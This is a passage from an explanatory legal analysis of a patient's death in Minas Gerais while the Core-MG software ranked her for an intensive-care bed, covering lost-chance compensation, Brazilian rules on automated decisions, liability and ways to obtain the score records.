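The second method pays too little if only bereaved families sue, although it sounds like the natural meaning of a lost chance. Out of 100 such patients, 37 die, and the delay causes 17 of those deaths. Full compensation for 17 deaths would be R$1.7 million. Under the second method, the 37 families would receive R$17,000 each, or R$629,000 in total, while under the third they would receive R$46,000 each, or about R$1.7 million. The third method therefore makes the state pay for roughly the harm it does, although no one can identify which 17 families are owed the full amount.

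In Molina's case, an expert would need to estimate her chances at the time a suitable bed should have been available. The earlier that was, the larger the lost chance is likely to have been.

### The rules on automated decisions

The family's complaint that "it's the Core" that decides who is gravely ill raises a separate legal question, which is whether the state may let software make that decision. Four sets of rules bear on it:

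| Rule | In force in early June 2026? | Binding on the state health department? |
|---|---|---|
| Federal policy on SUS regulation | Yes | Yes |
| Data protection law, Article 20 | Yes | Yes, but only for decisions based solely on automated processing |
| Federal Council of Medicine, Resolution 2.454 | Depends on its date of effect | Not directly, because it governs doctors |
| AI bill, PL 2338/2023 | No | It would be, if it became law |

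**The federal policy** is the least known of these rules and fits the complaint best. The health ministry adopted it in 2008 and kept it in its consolidated rules in 2017. As CIJMG quotes it, regulating access to care includes medical regulation based on protocols, risk classification and other priority criteria. Software can apply a protocol under this policy, but the regulation has to remain medical. If a program or clerical staff effectively settled a patient's priority without a doctor considering it, the family could argue that the state had broken its own system's rules, without having to show that the program used AI.

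Brazil's data protection law, the LGPD, has been in force since 2020 and covers public bodies. Article 20 lets people ask for a review of decisions that affect their interests and are based solely on automated processing of their personal data. The organisation must also explain its criteria and procedures on request, though it may withhold trade secrets. If it does, the national data protection authority can audit the system for discrimination.

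The state would rely on the word "solely" in Article 20. If a doctor reassessed Molina's request, as Agência Minas reports that doctors do for every patient, the article probably didn't apply. The family could reply that a doctor who approves whatever appears on the screen isn't really deciding.

A European ruling supports that reply. In December 2023 the European Union's highest court decided a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. It held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a bank relies heavily on the score. Brazil's law borrows a lot from the European one, but Brazilian judges don't have to follow European rulings.

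Article 20 is also weak because it no longer explicitly requires a human to carry out the review. The original 2018 text did, but the government removed that requirement. Congress tried to restore it in 2019, and the president vetoed the attempt. An organisation can therefore argue that a second automated check is enough.

It is also too slow for intensive care. Other laws set the deadlines for public bodies to handle such requests, and the freedom-of-information law gives them 20 days. Molina died within about five days of entering hospital.

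Article 18 of the LGPD may fit her case better. It lets people have incomplete, inaccurate or outdated data corrected, whether a human or a machine makes the decision. If Core-MG was ranking her on old blood tests, this was the relevant right. But the data protection authority took the view in 2023 that the law doesn't cover data about people who have died, so her relatives would have trouble using either article now.

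**Resolution 2.454** is the Federal Council of Medicine's first set of rules on AI in medicine. According to CI-IA Saúde's *Boletim* (2026), the newsletter of a research centre for AI in health at the Federal University of Minas Gerais, the resolution treats AI as a tool that supports clinical decisions and health management. It requires human supervision and openness about the use of AI, and leaves final responsibility for diagnosis, treatment and prognosis with the doctor alone.

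The council published the resolution on 27 February 2026, but CI-IA Saúde gives no effective date. If the resolution took effect on publication, it applied while Molina was waiting. If the council gave doctors and hospitals 180 days to adapt, which is a common transition period, the resolution took effect on 26 August, almost three months after her death.

The council has authority over doctors, not governments, so it could discipline a regulating doctor who let a program decide, but it could not order the health department to redesign the program. Its power to discipline doctors still puts some pressure on the department, which can't run a regulation centre without doctors willing to work there.

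It is also uncertain whether the resolution covers a bed queue. Deciding who gets a bed first is not exactly diagnosis or treatment, though a doctor can hardly do it without judging the patient's prognosis. If Core-MG adds up points that people set in advance, the department could say that it isn't AI. CI-IA Saúde also points out that the resolution lacks objective criteria for classifying risk, standards for clinical validation and a way to audit systems. A doctor trying to comply could not tell from the resolution how much testing a severity score needs.

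**The AI bill** would apply directly to the department. The Senate passed it in December 2024, and at the start of 2026 it was before a special committee of the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house. The Senate's version gives organisations about two years after publication to comply with most of its duties, so those duties could not have applied in June 2026 even if the deputies had passed the bill immediately.

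Under that version, the high-risk uses of AI include setting priorities for essential public services such as emergency medical care, as well as some tools that help doctors with diagnosis and procedures. Organisations would have to test such systems, keep records of how they operate and assess their effects in advance. People affected would be able to ask for an explanation, contest the result and have a human review it.

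These duties would address several of the complaints at the July hearing, particularly the one about missing safety tests. But the bill may not cover a simple table of points, because it defines AI as a system that infers how to produce its results from the data it receives. A wrong table can delay a patient as much as a wrong machine-learning model. If Core-MG's score is rule-based, as seems likely, the older SUS policy could protect patients better than a new law on AI.

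### Who could be responsible

The state is the obvious defendant. It runs Core-MG, it normally handles urgent admissions, and Article 37 makes it liable for harm caused by the people who work for it. The family could sue it without first identifying which employee or line of code was at fault.

The family could not easily sue the regulating doctor. In 2019 the Supreme Court ruled that people harmed by a public agent must sue the public body, which can then recover the money from the agent if the agent acted carelessly or deliberately. The same rule applies to a bedside doctor working for the public service. A complaint to the regional medical council can proceed without a lawsuit.

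This protection matters because Resolution 2.454 makes the doctor solely responsible for decisions that software has influenced. If Furtado is right that the system would not accept a higher severity level, it would be unfair to hold a doctor responsible for a score they could not change. It would be fairer to hold the department responsible, since it chose the design.

Molina's first hospital could share liability if its staff entered the wrong diagnosis, left old results on the form or started antibiotics late. If it is a private or charitable hospital with an SUS contract, the constitution holds it to the same strict standard as a public one. A hospital that wrongly refused her could also be liable, and the city of Juiz de Fora could be liable if its own regulation centre delayed her getting a bed. The leukaemia award shows that a court may make the state and a municipality pay together.

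The developer is a less convenient defendant. If Core-MG runs on the platform from LAIS, a laboratory at a federal university, adding the university to the suit could move the whole case to the federal courts, which hear claims against federal bodies. The family would gain little from this, because the state is liable to them for the systems it uses, whoever wrote them. The state has more reason to pursue the developer, though whether it could recover anything would depend on their agreement. The developer may also have a good defence if its code correctly followed the department's own protocols.

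### How a court could get the score and its history

The family can request the woman's chart without going to court. Since 2014 the Federal Council of Medicine has recommended that hospitals give a dead patient's chart to the surviving spouse or other close relatives who ask for it. The chart should include the test results, the treatment times and perhaps copies of what staff sent to the regulation centre.

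The family could start with a freedom-of-information request for Core-MG's records. The law bars public bodies from refusing information that someone needs to defend fundamental rights in court. The department might still object that the request involves private medical data. The family could then try *habeas data*, a constitutional action for obtaining personal records from public databases. The courts have allowed a widow to use it for her late husband's records.

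A better option may be early production of evidence, which a judge can order before any suit for damages so that people can find out whether they have a case. The family could ask for the history of Molina's request, learn whether a doctor had reviewed the 6.8, and then decide whether to sue and for what.

The state would struggle to claim that no such history exists, because Agência Minas advertised the traceability of requests as one of the system's benefits. If the department refused to produce these records without a good reason, the judge could accept as true what the family wanted to prove with them. Judges are more reluctant to do this against a government than against a company, because public money is at stake. They can also shift the burden of proof to the side that can more easily get the evidence, which here is plainly the state.

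The history would show the score, but the court would also need to know how the system calculated it. If the score was rule-based, an expert can recalculate it by hand from the table of points and Molina's data. If it came from a machine-learning model, the expert needs the exact version that was running from 2 to 6 June. The department planned to keep adjusting the system, so the family's lawyers would be wise to ask early for an order preserving that version.

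Trade secrets should not be a serious obstacle. A judge can seal the documents and let only the expert and the lawyers see them. A public university's laboratory and a state health department would struggle to explain why patients' priority for intensive care should be a commercial secret. Other patients' privacy is a stronger objection, since the family needs to know who went ahead of Molina. The department could address this by replacing names with numbers and removing other identifying details.

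Prosecutors could get the records without waiting for the family. MPMG's *Termo de Cooperação Técnica*, its agreement with the state in a file opened in 2021, gave them access to admission and transfer requests in SUSfácil, including sensitive medical data. The agreement names SUSfácil specifically, so if nobody extended it to Core-MG, prosecutors could no longer see the queue directly after the old system closed on 19 May. That could explain why they told the July hearing that they could not see how many patients had died waiting.

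Prosecutors don't depend on that agreement, however, because Brazilian law lets them demand documents from any public body as part of a civil inquiry, giving it at least ten working days to respond. They could compare Molina's request with thousands of others, which her family could hardly afford to do, and check whether other patients' scores had failed to rise as their conditions worsened.
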